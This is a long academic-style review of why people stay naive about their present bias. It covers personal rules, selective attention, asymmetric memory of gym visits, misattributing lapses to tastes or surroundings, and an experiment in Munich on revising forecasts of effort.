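### When each lapse is a precedent

In Bénabou and Tirole's *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), people learn about their willpower from their own behaviour and know that they do. They cannot accurately recall how strong a past temptation was, so they judge their willpower by whether they gave in. A lapse lowers their confidence, and if it falls low enough, they may see no point in trying the next day. A rule such as "never skip a day" can therefore restrain someone even though nobody enforces it.

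The task from the first section takes 8 units of effort and brings a benefit of 10. To someone with a β of 0.7, doing it today looks worth −1 and doing it tomorrow looks worth 1.4. If they think today's choice won't affect tomorrow's, they will skip today. If they believe that skipping today would make them skip tomorrow too, they will compare doing the task on both days, worth 0.4, with doing it on neither, worth 0, and will do it today.

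A weak-willed person who keeps a rule for fear of setting a precedent can behave exactly like a strong-willed one. Their bias then doesn't show in their behavior, so experience has less chance to correct their good opinion of their willpower. That opinion also helps them, since Bénabou and Tirole find that people with the same preferences generally show more self-control when they are more confident in it.

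The fear of setting a precedent can also do harm. Some people allow themselves no exceptions, even when keeping the rule does them no good, because they would take any exception as proof of weakness. Bénabou and Tirole explain some cases of workaholism and anorexia this way. They also argue that people who grow up under strict external control get little chance to test their willpower and may later trust themselves too little to try, much like Ali's pessimistic Planner.

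A personal rule restrains people only if they expect to remember their lapses. In *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2001) point out that people who fail to control their behaviour often keep poor track of it, and that keeping a journal often reduces impulsive behaviour. They suggest that twelve-step programmes and weekly confession work partly by making people think about what they have done. But after a lapse, people have a reason to forget it or excuse it.

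In 2004, Bénabou and Tirole knew of no study that directly tested whether people keep such rules because they care about their reputation with themselves. The closest evidence was an experiment by Kirby and Guastello, which supported the related idea that people resist a temptation because they fear that giving in now would mean giving in again later.

### Lapses that people do not count

Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2018) argue in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* that people can keep a mistaken belief because the belief itself guides what they pay attention to. They ignore or discard whatever it makes seem unimportant. This is the paper's reply to a common criticism of theories of mistaken belief, that people should recognise their error once they see things they had thought unlikely. The 2023 version lists naivety about present bias among the errors to which the analysis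 applies, which could explain how someone might break the same plan fifty times and not notice. Schwartzstein's *Selective Attention and Learning* (2014) studied a related problem, in which people systematically fail to take in one kind of information.

The person in the earlier example does a daily task on 70% of days but predicts 90%. If they are certain of their β̂ and know the range of possible costs, they think they can work out from these how often they will do the task, so they see no reason to keep count. Each morning they need to know only what the task will cost that day. They may know they skipped it yesterday and still never add up the skipped days, even though a full count after a hundred days would make their belief look absurd.

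A belief that can last in this way is called *attentionally stable*. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) explains that, as evidence accumulates, a false theory may come to look infinitely less likely than the truth, but someone who attends only to a coarse summary of the evidence will not see this.

People can still discover the error by accident if they need the same information for another purpose. A gym member choosing between a flat fee and paying for each visit has a reason to count their visits, even if they have no doubts about their self-control. Someone unsure how demanding a task is might also keep count to find out. The count would show that their forecast was wrong, but they might blame the task instead of themselves.

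People who postpone thinking about their present bias can still learn about it later from their past behaviour, but those who paid no attention to their lapses may remember too little to learn from, and will then need a written record or another person to tell them.

Carrera and colleagues told gym members about their past attendance. This removed only about a quarter of the members' naivety, which suggests that failing to keep count of their visits was at most part of the problem.

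## The case that people misremember what they did

People who look back over their record can still misjudge it if they remember the times they kept to a plan more often than the times they did not. This is called asymmetric recall. A trip to the gym is easier to remember than an evening spent at home instead. People may also prefer to forget their lapses, as Bénabou and Tirole suggest. Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2024) show in *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control* that asymmetric recall, whatever its cause, can sustain a false belief forever. They also find evidence of it among gym members.

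### How the false belief lasts

In their model, a person remembers what they did on some days and guesses about the others based on what they believe is typical of them. Suppose a gym member goes on 23 of 100 days. They remember each visit with probability 0.7 and each absence with probability 0.5, but assume they are equally likely to forget either. The table shows what happens on average once their belief has settled.

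| | Visits | Absences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the member did | 23 | 77 | 100 |
| Days they remember | 16 | 39 | 55 |
| Guesses about forgotten days | 13 | 32 | 45 |
| Their estimate of what they did | 29 | 71 | 100 |

Visits make up about 29% of the days the member remembers. If they believe that they typically go on 29% of days, they will assume the same rate for the days they have forgotten and estimate 29% for the whole period.

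Nothing the member remembers contradicts this belief. They forecast that they will go on 29% of days, and when they look back, they think they did. They also have no reason to distrust their memory, because they expect to remember about 55% of days of either kind and they do remember 55 days out of 100.

The belief moves towards 29% from any starting point. Suppose that every 100 days the member adopts their latest estimate as their new belief about what is typical. If they start at 41%, they assume they made 19 visits on the forgotten days and estimate 35% overall. Their next estimate is 32%, and later ones approach 29%. If they start with the correct belief of 23%, their estimates rise to 27% and then 28%. Experience therefore reduces an optimistic member's error without eliminating it, and it makes an accurate member optimistic.

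The error lasts only if recall is asymmetric and the person underestimates the asymmetry. If the member were equally likely to forget visits and absences, visits would make up 23% of the remembered days on average, however many days they forgot. If they knew the two probabilities, they could work out that they went on only about 15% of the forgotten days, and would arrive at 23% again. In general, if μ is the true share of days with a visit and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the probabilities of remembering a visit and an absence, the highest belief that can last is

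ρ₁μ / (ρ₁μ + ρ₀(1 − μ)).

A person who forgot every absence could go on believing that they never missed a day.

These beliefs are about attendance, and their implications for self-control depend on the person's other beliefs. The person with β = 0.7 in the earlier example does a task on 70% of days but predicts 90% because their β̂ is 0.9. If they know the range of costs, they can work out β̂ from how often they think they do the task. With the gym member's recall probabilities, over 100 days they will remember 49 of the 70 days they did the task and 15 of the 30 days they skipped it. Their β̂ will fall to about 0.77 and stay there. To keep it at 0.9, they would have to be only about a quarter as likely to remember a skipped day as a day they did the task. A moderate difference in recall can therefore keep people somewhat naive, but the difference would have to be much larger to keep them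 extremely naive.

The argument also assumes that people form their beliefs by recalling what they did. Someone who revised β̂ every evening could safely forget the day, because the belief would already reflect it. Asymmetric recall distorts beliefs when people don't think about a lapse at the time and try to reconstruct their record later.

### What gym members remembered

Sial and colleagues used data from Carrera and colleagues' gym experiment, which recruited 1,292 members and had a final sample of 1,242. On average they had belonged to the gym for 1,001 days, so most had plenty of experience to learn from. Members first reported on how many of the past 100 days they had gone to the gym, then forecast their visits over the next four weeks. The researchers compared their reports of past visits with the gym's card-swipe records.

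On average, members thought they had gone on 32% of days, but they had gone on 23%. Just over a third were right to within 5 percentage points, and 90% of the rest had overestimated. Members were even more optimistic about the future. Those who received no reward for coming had forecast that they would go on 41% of days but went on 26%.

People can overestimate how well they did without forgetting bad results more often than good ones. Roy-Chowdhury, in *Self-Confidence and Motivated Memory Loss*, found that teenagers made more errors in recalling low mathematics grades than high ones, and that their memories were more flattering after a longer delay. But a pupil who forgets good and bad grades equally often, and guesses "good" when unsure, would also make more errors about low grades, because the guess is right for the forgotten good grades and wrong for the forgotten bad ones. Sial and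 colleagues point out that many findings of this kind could reflect optimistic guesses instead of selective forgetting.

They used the pattern of members' answers to separate the two. For each extra visit a member had made, the estimate rose by about one visit. If members had forgotten half their visits, it would have risen by only about half a visit, so they must have remembered nearly all of them. But the fitted line implies that a member who had never gone would have reported about 9 visits in 100 days. In the model, people can imagine visits only on days they have forgotten. This member is unlikely to have assumed that they went on more than 41% of those days, the rate members forecast for the future, so they must have forgotten at least a fifth of their absences. By this reasoning, members were at least 19 percentage points more likely to remember a visit than an absence.

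Members' overestimates hardly shrank with attendance, which does not fit the model well. Frequent visitors have fewer absences to forget, so under the model someone who went on half the days would overestimate by about half as much as someone who never went. Frequent visitors may assume more visits on the days they forget, which would help to explain the mismatch. But some members may simply have given generous answers, in which case the calculation would overstate how many absences they had forgotten.

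Members earned nothing for an accurate answer, which makes overstated answers more of a concern. The researchers offered no reward because they wanted the question to be comparable with the forecasts, and rewarding accurate forecasts would have affected behaviour. With such a reward, a member who wanted to exercise more could have forecast too many visits to give themselves a reason to go. Sial and colleagues argue that careless answers would mostly weaken the associations they found. Members also knew that the researchers would see their card records, so they could not expect to impress anyone by exaggerating.

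Paying people to remember accurately might not have made much difference. Saucet and Villeval (2019) studied how people remember dividing money between themselves and someone else, and found that paying for accuracy improved recall only among those who had behaved altruistically. PsyPost's *Selfish people misremember their actions* describes a similar experiment in which less generous participants tended to remember giving more than they had, even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy. Saucet and Villeval, however, found selective forgetting but no clear evidence that mistaken memories were too flattering. Both studies also concern generosity, which people may have stronger reasons to misremember than their gym visits.

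Even if the recall figures are right, they do not fully explain the optimistic forecasts. A person who remembered all their visits and 80% of their absences could keep expecting to go on at most 27% of days. To keep expecting 41%, they would have to forget more than half of their absences. Members also expected to go on 41% of days when they remembered going on only 32%, whereas in the model the two figures eventually become equal. Sial and colleagues infer that members' beliefs may not have settled yet, and that more experience would reduce their optimism without ending it. The average member had belonged for almost three years, so they would have to be learning very slowly. I think it more likely that members did not base their forecasts on memory alone.

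### Poor memory and naivety

Sial and colleagues split the members into two groups by how much they had overestimated their past attendance. They estimated β and β̂ for each group from attendance, forecasts and the amounts that members would pay for rewards.

| | Smaller overestimate of past visits | Larger overestimate of past visits |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| β̂ | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Share of their present bias they were aware of | 47% | 25% |
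| Forecast gap | 12 points | 17 points |
| Amount they would pay to make one more visit | $2.53 | $0.97 |

Members with worse recall were as present-biased as the others but much less aware of it. They would also pay less for an incentive to visit more often, presumably because they thought they needed less help.

Members with flattering memories might instead have underestimated how busy they would be. To check this, the researchers fitted a version of the model in which both groups had the same β̂ but different expectations about the costs of going. This version could reproduce the difference in forecasts, but it implied that both groups would pay about the same to change their behaviour, when the group with better recall would actually pay more than two and a half times as much. So the groups seem to have differed in their beliefs about their self-control.

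This does not show that bad memory made people naive, because naivety could also produce the flattering memory. A naive member thinks they usually go to the gym, so they will too often assume they went on days they have forgotten. Naivety and flattering memory would then be correlated even if memory had no effect on β̂. Sial and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that biased memory causes naivety. Conlon notes that biased expectations often accompany biased memories in other areas, such as workplace productivity and stock market returns, but the same question about cause arises there. To test whether memory causes naivety, researchers would have to change what people remember and then measure whether their beliefs about self-control change.

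The reason for the asymmetry is also uncertain. In their current abstract, Sial and colleagues report "suggestive evidence that memory is motivated". In the model, the false belief lasts whether people forget absences out of embarrassment or because the absences are dull. But the remedy may differ, since someone who wants to forget their absences may also avoid looking at a record of them.

### Misremembered choices about money

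In *Remembering past present biases* (2026), Bakó, Ertl and Kiss tested whether present-biased people misremember their own impatient choices. On two occasions, university students chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. In an example from Corvinus University of Budapest's *We misremember our past decisions to seem more disciplined* (2026), students first chose between about €25 in two weeks and the same amount in four weeks. The later payment then gradually increased over eleven further choices. The point at which a student switched to the later payment showed how much they needed in return for waiting.

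On the second visit, students could have the smaller payment immediately. On a third, the researchers randomly assigned them to recall their choices from one of the two earlier visits. When the choices had involved immediate rewards, present-biased students remembered them less accurately than students whose preferences were consistent over time. The present-biased students tended to remember switching to the later payment at an earlier point than they had, which made them seem more patient.

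Bakó and colleagues interpret this as self-flattering memory, but they also consider whether noisy thinking could explain it. If a student's answers vary somewhat at random and happen to be unusually impatient on the second visit, the student will look present-biased. If they later reconstruct their answers from what they would normally choose, they will remember being more patient than they were, without any wish to flatter themselves.

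The same process should work in reverse for "future-biased" students, who became more patient when they could have money immediately, so they should remember being less patient than they were. The researchers found that inconsistent students in general had less accurate memories, which is what noise would produce. They also found clearly distinct patterns among present-biased and future-biased students, but this is evidence against noise only if the two groups' errors were not simply mirror images of each other.

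Choices about money are also an imperfect measure of present bias. A student who takes €25 today can spend it later, so the choice does not show when they want to enjoy it. They may take the money early because they are short of cash or doubt that the later payment will arrive. Carrera and colleagues cite a study by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin in which women who seemed present-biased about money were more likely to want commitment, but the study found no significant association when it measured present bias with rice or ice cream. A student who had a good reason to take the early payment would not regard it as a lapse, so they would have no reason to hide it from themselves.

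Virginia Tech's *Battling for Balance* (2017) describes research by Frank May, who found that people who have a chance to indulge may distort their memories of past behaviour to justify it. More impulsive people were more likely to do this. For example, someone might tell themselves that they have been good on their diet lately and can have some cake. In such cases, the false memory hides the last lapse and also contributes directly to the next one.

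May's results and those of Bakó and colleagues suggest that people with stronger present bias have less accurate memories. But the two groups of gym members had almost the same β. Sial and colleagues do not expect their result to hold everywhere, and they cite a laboratory experiment by Chew, Huang and Zhao in which people with flattering false memories of a test were more likely to be present-biased about money. Where this pattern holds, the people who lapse most often also have the least reliable memories to learn from.

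### Showing people their record

If false memories keep people naive, an accurate record should help. May recommends keeping a journal, and Bakó suggests decision logs and reminders. Carrera and colleagues gave some of the gym members an accurate record of their visits, after asking them how often they had gone in the past 100 days but before asking for forecasts.

In the first round of the experiment, a random half of the 350 participants saw a graph of their weekly visits over the past 20 weeks. The graph had no effect on their forecasts or on how much they would pay to change their behaviour.

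The researchers strengthened the treatment in the next two rounds, which had 942 participants. Half of the members saw the same kind of graph and estimated their average weekly visits while looking at it. They also learned that participants in the first round had overestimated their future attendance by about one visit a week. These members forecast fewer visits and were willing to pay more to change their behaviour. They were aware of an estimated 49% of their present bias, compared with 30% among members who did not get the information.

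The record may therefore have contributed little to this greater awareness. Sial and colleagues think the news about other participants probably made the difference. If the stronger treatment had worked by correcting members' memories, it might have had a larger effect on those with more exaggerated memories, but they found no sign of this. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the news, because the stronger treatment also made members study the graph more closely. The first round was also small, with about 175 people in each group, so the graph alone may have had an effect too small to detect.

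Oddly, the gym members learned more from other members' mistakes than from their own attendance. In the procrastination experiment in Fedyk's *Asymmetric Naïveté* (2025), participants expected other people to be present-biased but not themselves. Their predictions implied a β of 0.87 for others and 1.03 for themselves, when their actual β was 0.82. But the gym members heard that people who had made the same forecast at the same gym had been too optimistic, which may have been harder to dismiss than a general claim that people are present-biased.

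The stronger treatment also reduced demand for contracts that paid $80 only if a member came often enough. Without any reward, members forecast an average of 11.5 visits in four weeks and made 7.2. Someone who expects to come 11 or 12 times anyway may see little risk in a contract that requires 12 visits, while someone who has learned to expect fewer is more likely to notice that they could lose the money.

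Members who overestimated their past attendance were also more likely to accept such a contract, by 2.4 percentage points for every 10 points of overestimation. Some people therefore seem to have signed up because they had forgotten how often they didn't attend.

Members who saw the graph and kept their forecasts may have had trouble interpreting it, or they may have accepted it as accurate and still expected to do better. The graph showed how often they had gone to the gym, but not why they had stayed away. A member who blamed a busy term could believe every figure in it and still expect to go more often once the term ended.

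## The case that people explain their lapses by something else

Heidhues and colleagues model people who remember what they did but not why. These people never revise β̂, their belief about their own present bias, so they explain their lapses by changing their view of the activity. A smoker who smokes more than they intended may come to believe that cigarettes help them concentrate. In the model, such people eventually predict their own behaviour correctly, but they often behave worse than they would if they knew how present-biased they were.

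### From a lapse to a false belief

Suppose that a student decides each week how many hours, a, to spend at parties. At the moment of choice they maximise

−a²/2 + φa − βκa

where φ (phi) is the appeal of parties that week and κ (kappa) is the later cost of each hour in lost sleep and study. The first term makes each further hour less enjoyable than the one before. The student therefore spends φ − βκ hours at parties.

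The appeal φ is the average of two things. One is M, the lasting pull that parties have for this student. The other is a signal that varies randomly around M from week to week, such as news of who is coming. The student has to learn M from experience.

Let M be 5, κ be 1 and β be 0.7. By their own long-run standard (β = 1), the student should spend an average of 5 − 1 = 4 hours a week at parties. A sophisticated student would spend 5 − 0.7 = 4.3 hours. A partially naive student with β̂ = 0.9 who starts with the correct belief about M will predict 5 − 0.9 = 4.1 hours but also spend 4.3.

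The naive student remembers the hours but not the signals. They assume they subtracted 0.9 for the later costs, so the appeal of parties must have averaged 4.3 + 0.9 = 5.2. They had thought that M was 5, so they infer that the signals must have averaged 5.4 to bring the appeal up to 5.2, when the signals actually averaged 5. The student concludes that parties are more fun than they had thought, and this belief makes the next party more appealing.

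| | Belief about M | Predicted hours | Actual hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive student at first | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Naive student partway | 5.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Naive student in the long run | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Sophisticated student | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

### Why the belief settles

At 5.4, the student has no reason to change their mind, because they spend the 4.5 hours a week they expect to. The variation from week to week also matches their expectations.

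Heidhues and colleagues call such a belief a *self-observation equilibrium*. Suppose that a person acts on some belief about M and later works out, using that belief and β̂, which signals must have led to their actions. The belief is stable if no other value of M would explain those inferred signals better. When the signals follow a normal distribution, this means that their average must equal the belief itself. If l is the share of φ that comes from M, which is one half here, the stable belief is

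M + (β̂ − β)κ / (1 − l) = 5 + 0.2/0.5 = 5.4.

The division by 1 − l accounts for the weight of each signal, which is one half here. To explain 0.2 hours of unexpected partying, the student has to infer a signal 0.4 higher than the real one. A student who is fairly sure of M overestimates every signal by the same 0.4, whatever they currently believe, so the average of the inferred signals approaches 5.4. The error is smaller at first, when each signal also changes the student's estimate of M.

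Convergence is harder to prove in general, because the way people interpret an old choice depends on what they believed when they made it. In principle, their beliefs could cycle or drift without limit. The paper proves that beliefs settle under some technical conditions, chiefly that each action points to a single signal and that people never misread a signal by more than some fixed amount. As memories accumulate, each new one moves the belief less, and random fluctuations cancel out. The belief moves toward the average of the inferred signals until the two are equal.

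The result also requires people to forget their reasons. A student who remembered the signals would learn that M is 5 despite having the wrong β̂, and would keep predicting 4.1 hours and spending 4.3. But a student who trusts their β̂ has little reason to keep track of the signals, because they think they can work them out later from what they did. This student would need a record of how appealing each party had seemed beforehand. A diary of hours spent at parties would not help, because they already remember those hours.

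People can also revise their beliefs about later consequences. In a second version of the model, they know how much they enjoy the activity but are unsure how much harm it does. With the same β and β̂, and equal weight again on the lasting harm and the current signal, they come to believe that the typical harm is about 60% of its true level. They then act like someone who knows the true harm but has a β of 0.54. When an activity is unpleasant now and beneficial later, as exercise often is, they come to exaggerate its unpleasantness or underestimate its benefits.

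### Right forecasts and worse behaviour

The student who has settled at 5.4 predicts their own behaviour correctly but still misjudges the present bias that causes it. Heidhues and colleagues call this *apparent sophistication*. The first section described someone who kept β̂ at 0.9 and forecast correctly because they held a wrong belief about a task's costs. The party example shows how ordinary learning could lead to such a belief.

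An observer who compares the student's forecasts with their behaviour will find no gap and conclude that β̂ equals β. If the observer also asks what the student would pay per hour to spend slightly less time at parties, the answer is (1 − β̂)κ, or 0.1, which correctly implies that β̂ is 0.9. An observer who assumes that students know how much they enjoy parties will then estimate β at 0.9 and M at 5.4, exactly as the student does, and put the ideal time at 4.4 hours instead of 4. In an earlier version of the paper, Heidhues and colleagues pointed out that testing for naivety by comparing forecasts with behaviour assumes that people draw no conclusions about themselves, right or wrong. They believe that the test has already misled researchers about experienced payday borrowers.

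The naive student also does worse as their forecasts improve. They now spend 0.5 hours a week more at parties than they should by their long-run standard, compared with 0.3 hours more for a sophisticated student. Because the loss grows with the square of the excess, the naive student's loss is nearly three times as large. Even with their present bias, they would spend less time at parties if they knew how much they really enjoyed them.

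Learning their β would also change what the student does in the moment, unlike in the standard models. If the student learned that their β was 0.7, they could reinterpret their past and return to the correct belief about M. They would then spend 4.3 hours at parties instead of 4.5, without any commitment.

The student's behaviour can look like addiction, although nothing about parties in the model is physically addictive. At the start they predict that they will go out for 4.1 hours in every future week, but the actual average rises from 4.3 to 4.5. The more they have gone out, the more they think they like it, and the more they go out now. The rise is steeper when going out has worse later consequences, because the student then makes larger mistakes at the beginning. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that this may help explain compulsive gambling, shopping and gaming.

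Smokers hold some of the beliefs the model predicts. Studies cited in the paper find that smokers are more likely than ex-smokers to think smoking is enjoyable or helps them relax, socialise or concentrate. Smokers generally know that smoking is dangerous, but they tend to think the danger applies less to them or that other activities are just as risky. People who hold one of these beliefs also tend to hold the others, although the beliefs have little logical connection. The model explains this by differences in naivety, since more naive people have more unexpected smoking to explain and so need more excuses. But people who enjoy smoking more are presumably less likely to quit, and smokers may simply want to feel better about a habit they can't give up.

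Experiments provide more direct evidence that people misread their own tastes, though not that they do so by looking back at their lapses. In one that Heidhues and colleagues cite, experimenters made some people thirstier before they tried a new drink, and those people later wanted it more. They apparently mistook a temporary thirst for a lasting preference.

Beliefs about an activity can also change in a way that supports self-control. Bönisch, König and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked students on a large university course how much they thought studying would pay off. The average estimate rose by about 20% as the exam approached and fell by about as much afterwards. The researchers think students raise these beliefs to motivate themselves. The misattribution model does not account for this pattern, because students who were making excuses for having studied too little would have lowered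 their estimates before the exam.

### What happens when circumstances change

A change in incentives can expose the mistake. Suppose the student learns of a new penalty of 1 for each hour at a party, payable later, so that κ rises from 1 to 2. They still believe that M is 5.4 and β is 0.9, so they predict 5.4 − 0.9 × 2 = 3.6 hours. The appeal of parties averages 5.2, halfway between their belief and the true M, and their actual β is 0.7, so they spend 5.2 − 0.7 × 2 = 3.8 hours. They cut back by 0.7 hours instead of the 0.9 they expected.

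The student is then surprised again, and gradually decides that parties must be even more fun than they had thought. Their belief about M rises to 5.8. Their time at parties goes back up to 4 hours, so the penalty reduces it by only 0.5 hours in the long run. If M made up more than about 78% of φ, the student would end up spending more time at parties than before the penalty. A sophisticated student would cut back from 4.3 hours to 3.6 and stay there.

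Heidhues and colleagues see a possible sign of this rebound in estimates of how much smokers value their own lives. In one study, smokers' long-run reactions to health information implied a value between $0.46 million and $2.44 million. In another, the extra pay smokers required for dangerous jobs implied a value of $7.32 million. Perhaps smokers explained away the health information after failing to cut back as much as they expected. But the studies appeared 24 years apart and used different methods, so the gap could have many other causes.

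The model also predicts errors when the immediate appeal of an activity changes. For example, someone who smokes heavily during a stressful work project would correctly predict that they will keep smoking until it ends, but overestimate how much they will cut back afterwards. In the usual models of naivety, this person would expect to smoke less from tomorrow even if nothing at work changed. So a smoker who says "I'll quit when things calm down" fits the misattribution model better than one who always says "I'll quit tomorrow".

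In a completely new setting, the person makes their original mistake again. Someone whose last diet failed may have learned that its restrictions were unbearable, but that is little help in predicting how they will cope with the next diet, so they will be too optimistic about that one too. If they had learned their β instead, they would use it to predict how they would cope with any diet.

### How much and when

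The student's false belief makes their behaviour worse because a higher value of either the lasting pull of parties or the weekly signal is a reason to go out more. Heidhues and colleagues prove that in all problems of this kind, people who are wrong about their motives make worse choices, judged by the motives they believe they have, provided that their real and supposed motives would always lead to different actions. People who do more of something than they expected come to believe they have reasons for doing it, and this belief leads them to do still more. The result also applies to people who think they are less patient than they are. Someone who saves more than they expected may decide that they have good reasons to save, and then save too much.

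Such problems are usually about how much of something to do. The result can fail for problems about when to do it, because the signal and the lasting factor may then be reasons for opposite choices. Being busy this morning is a reason to leave work until the afternoon, but being busy in general is a reason to start now, since the afternoon will probably be busy too.

Suppose someone divides each day's work between the morning and the afternoon, both are equally busy on average, and the value of leisure is logarithmic. On a morning when they are exactly as busy as usual, they would ideally do half the work before lunch. With a β of 0.7 and a correct idea of how busy they usually are, they do 0.7/1.7, or 41%. If their β̂ is 0.9, they expect to do 47%.

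When they see how much work they have put off, they conclude that their mornings were very busy. They eventually overestimate the usual value of their free time by about 29% (a factor of 0.9/0.7). An ordinary morning then seems quieter than usual, and they expect the afternoon to be busier, so they work more in the morning. They end up doing 47% of the work before lunch, as they predicted. A completely naive person would end up doing half, as someone with no present bias would.

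This exact correction occurs only if the expected value of free time in the afternoon rises in proportion to how busy the person thinks they usually are. If it rises with the square of how busy they think they are, the person with a β̂ of 0.9 will do 54% of the work in the morning, which is more than the ideal half. A still stronger response can make the harm arbitrarily large. The person predicts their behaviour correctly in all these cases, so an accurate forecast does not show whether their mistake has helped or hurt them. Heidhues and colleagues present the beneficial case only as a possibility.

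### Blaming the surroundings

*It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation* (Hestermann and Le Yaouanq, 2019), an earlier version of the article on overconfidence mentioned above, also applies its model to self-control. The person in this application is unsure of both their self-control and how tempting their surroundings are, and gives the truth some probability from the start.

Suppose that a smoker is trying to quit and that the share of days on which they succeed depends on both things.

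| | Tempting surroundings | Calm surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Weak self-control | 20% | 50% |
| Strong self-control | 50% | 80% |

The smoker has weak self-control but starts out 80% sure that it is strong. They think tempting and calm surroundings are equally common, and they live in calm ones. Over time they learn that they succeed on half of all days. This fits weak self-control in calm surroundings as well as it fits strong self-control in tempting ones, so they remain 80% sure that their self-control is strong. They predict their success rate correctly but blame their failures on temptation that isn't there. Here too, people can forecast correctly while misjudging their self-control, even though they aren't certain that it is strong.

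However, this smoker can move. They expect to succeed on 59% of days, on average, in new surroundings, so they look for another job or new friends. Sooner or later they end up somewhere tempting and succeed on only 20% of days. Someone with strong self-control would almost never do that badly for long, so the smoker learns that their self-control is weak. The next time they find calm surroundings, where they can do as well as their self-control allows, they stay.

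A pessimist may never learn that their self-control is strong. Suppose someone has strong self-control but is 80% sure that it is weak, and they succeed on half of all days in tempting surroundings. They think that their surroundings are probably calm already and that they would succeed on only 41% of days elsewhere. So they stay, although they could succeed on 80% of days in calm surroundings. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq show that the same contrast holds when people plan ahead. They remark that their result, like Ali's, makes it more puzzling that so many people remain naive.

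The people in this model blame their surroundings because they start out overconfident and then follow Bayes' rule, not because they want to protect their self-esteem. They also blame the surroundings when others fail, so an overconfident person who has failed will think more highly of other people who failed in the same surroundings than a realistic person would.

The two models make the same predictions as long as nothing changes, but they differ when someone tries a fifth diet after four have failed. In Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's model, each failure under new conditions makes it harder to blame the conditions, whereas a person with a fixed β̂ is as optimistic about the fifth diet as about the first. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq note that someone completely certain of their high ability would keep changing their surroundings forever. People who are less certain may also stay naive for a long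 time if they rarely change their surroundings. For example, a smoker who has spent twenty years in one job can still blame the job for their smoking.

### Does the fixed belief assume the answer?

The obvious objection to Heidhues and colleagues' model is that it fixes β̂ and so assumes what it should explain. Ali raised much the same objection to O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, and Hestermann and Le Yaouanq designed their model to avoid it.

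Heidhues and colleagues reply that these people are usually adults who have had many chances to learn about themselves. If they are still too optimistic, their optimism must be very resistant to evidence, and a fixed β̂ is a simple way to study the consequences. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed β̂ is not strictly accurate, because people do revise such beliefs. People may remain optimistic because they respond more to good news about themselves than to bad.

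People in the model also have less reason to reconsider than the objection suggests. Once the student has settled at 5.4, their forecasts match what happens. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) studies people who switch to a rival theory when it explains their experience better. It finds that a false theory can survive against every possible rival, including the true one, but only if it eventually fits the evidence perfectly. The student's belief meets this requirement as long as nothing changes.

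The student can stay somewhat naive without being certain of β̂. In the party example, a β of 0.7 with an M of 5 would produce the same record of hours as a β of 0.9 with an M of 5.4. A student who thought both were possible could not tell them apart from that record, however long it was. The same problem arises in Ali's example of a person unsure of both their self-control and how burdensome a task is.

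Heidhues and colleagues add that people may never be aware of the signals. The student may feel only an urge to stay at the party, without knowing how much of it comes from the party and how much from present bias. A person with a β of 0.7 at a fairly good party could feel the same urge as a person with a β of 0.9 at a very good one. In that case nothing contradicts the student's view of themselves even at the moment of choice, and a diary of their reasons would record only their interpretation.

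These replies are much weaker when circumstances change. With the new penalty, the two explanations no longer predict the same behaviour, and the student's forecast is wrong. To keep their β̂, the student must believe that M is 5.8, although their record before the penalty pointed to 5.4. The student in the model never compares the two periods, but if they did, they would have to suppose that parties became more fun just as the penalty began. Similarly, someone who has failed at ten diets must believe that nearly all of them were unusually hard. A fixed β̂ rules out the simpler explanation, but a person with any doubt about their self-control would probably think of it eventually.

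Repeated changes in incentives would therefore be a better test of the model than repeated forecasts under the same conditions. In the party example, the student overestimates their immediate response to a later penalty by about 29% (0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29). This error should be the same for the fifth penalty as for the first if β̂ is fixed, but should shrink if people are slowly learning their β.

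## Whether forecasts improve with repetition

The simplest way to test whether experience corrects people's beliefs about their self-control is to ask them for a forecast, let them act, and then ask again. If Ali is right, the gap between their forecasts and their behaviour should shrink as they see more of what they do. If people put off thinking about their self-control, the gap should last until something makes them think about it, and a researcher's question might be enough. People who selectively forget their lapses should learn well from recent behaviour but badly from older behaviour. Those who blame their lapses on the activity should learn to forecast their behaviour in that activity correctly, but be too optimistic again about a new one.

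In a short experiment in Munich, people learned about as much from their own behaviour as they should have. But in studies of gym visits and phone use, people were still too optimistic after a month of practice, and even after years.

### Two rounds in Munich

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann ran five sessions over three weeks in June 2018 with 187 participants, who practised two dull tasks in a laboratory and did everything else online. On each of two work dates about a week apart, they could complete up to 40 screens of a task. Each screen on the first date had 40 sliders to move to specified positions and took about three and a half minutes. The pay fell from €5 for the first five screens to 10 cents for the last five. Someone who stopped after 20 screens had worked for over an hour and earned €14 of a possible €17.10. The researchers counted 20 screens or more as high effort.

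About five days before each work date, participants chose a number of screens to commit to. Each time, the choice was binding for a random 5% of them, and the researchers excluded the 19 people it bound, leaving 168. Participants also estimated how likely they were to put in high effort, and a more accurate estimate gave them a better chance of winning €3.

| | First work date | Second work date |
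|---|---|---|
| Committed to high effort in advance | 70.2% | 58.3% |
| Average forecast of high effort | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Put in high effort | 53.6% | 43.5% |

Participants might have given high forecasts to put pressure on themselves. To check this, the researchers waited until participants had answered, then told a random half that this forecast would not affect their pay. That half worked about as much as the others, so the forecasts were probably sincere.

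Before the first work date, participants' average forecast for the second was 61.4%. After the first date, they lowered it to 53.7%. Whether they lowered it enough depends on how well effort on the first date predicted effort on the second. Of the 90 people who put in high effort on the first date, 66 (73.3%) did so again on the second, compared with 7 (9.0%) of the 78 who had fallen short. High effort on the first date was about 3.6 times as common among people who put in high effort on the second (66 of 73) as among those who did not (24 of 95). Falling short on the first date was 0.13 times as common (7 of 73, compared with 71 of 95).

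By Bayes' rule, the odds implied by a forecast should change by the same factors. A forecast of 61.4% means odds of 1.59 to 1. Success should raise these to about 5.7 to 1, or 85%, and failure should lower them to about 0.2 to 1, or 17%. The participants' new forecasts averaged 83.6% after success and 19.2% after failure. Neither average differs significantly from the Bayesian prediction, although an error of several points could have gone undetected in groups of this size.

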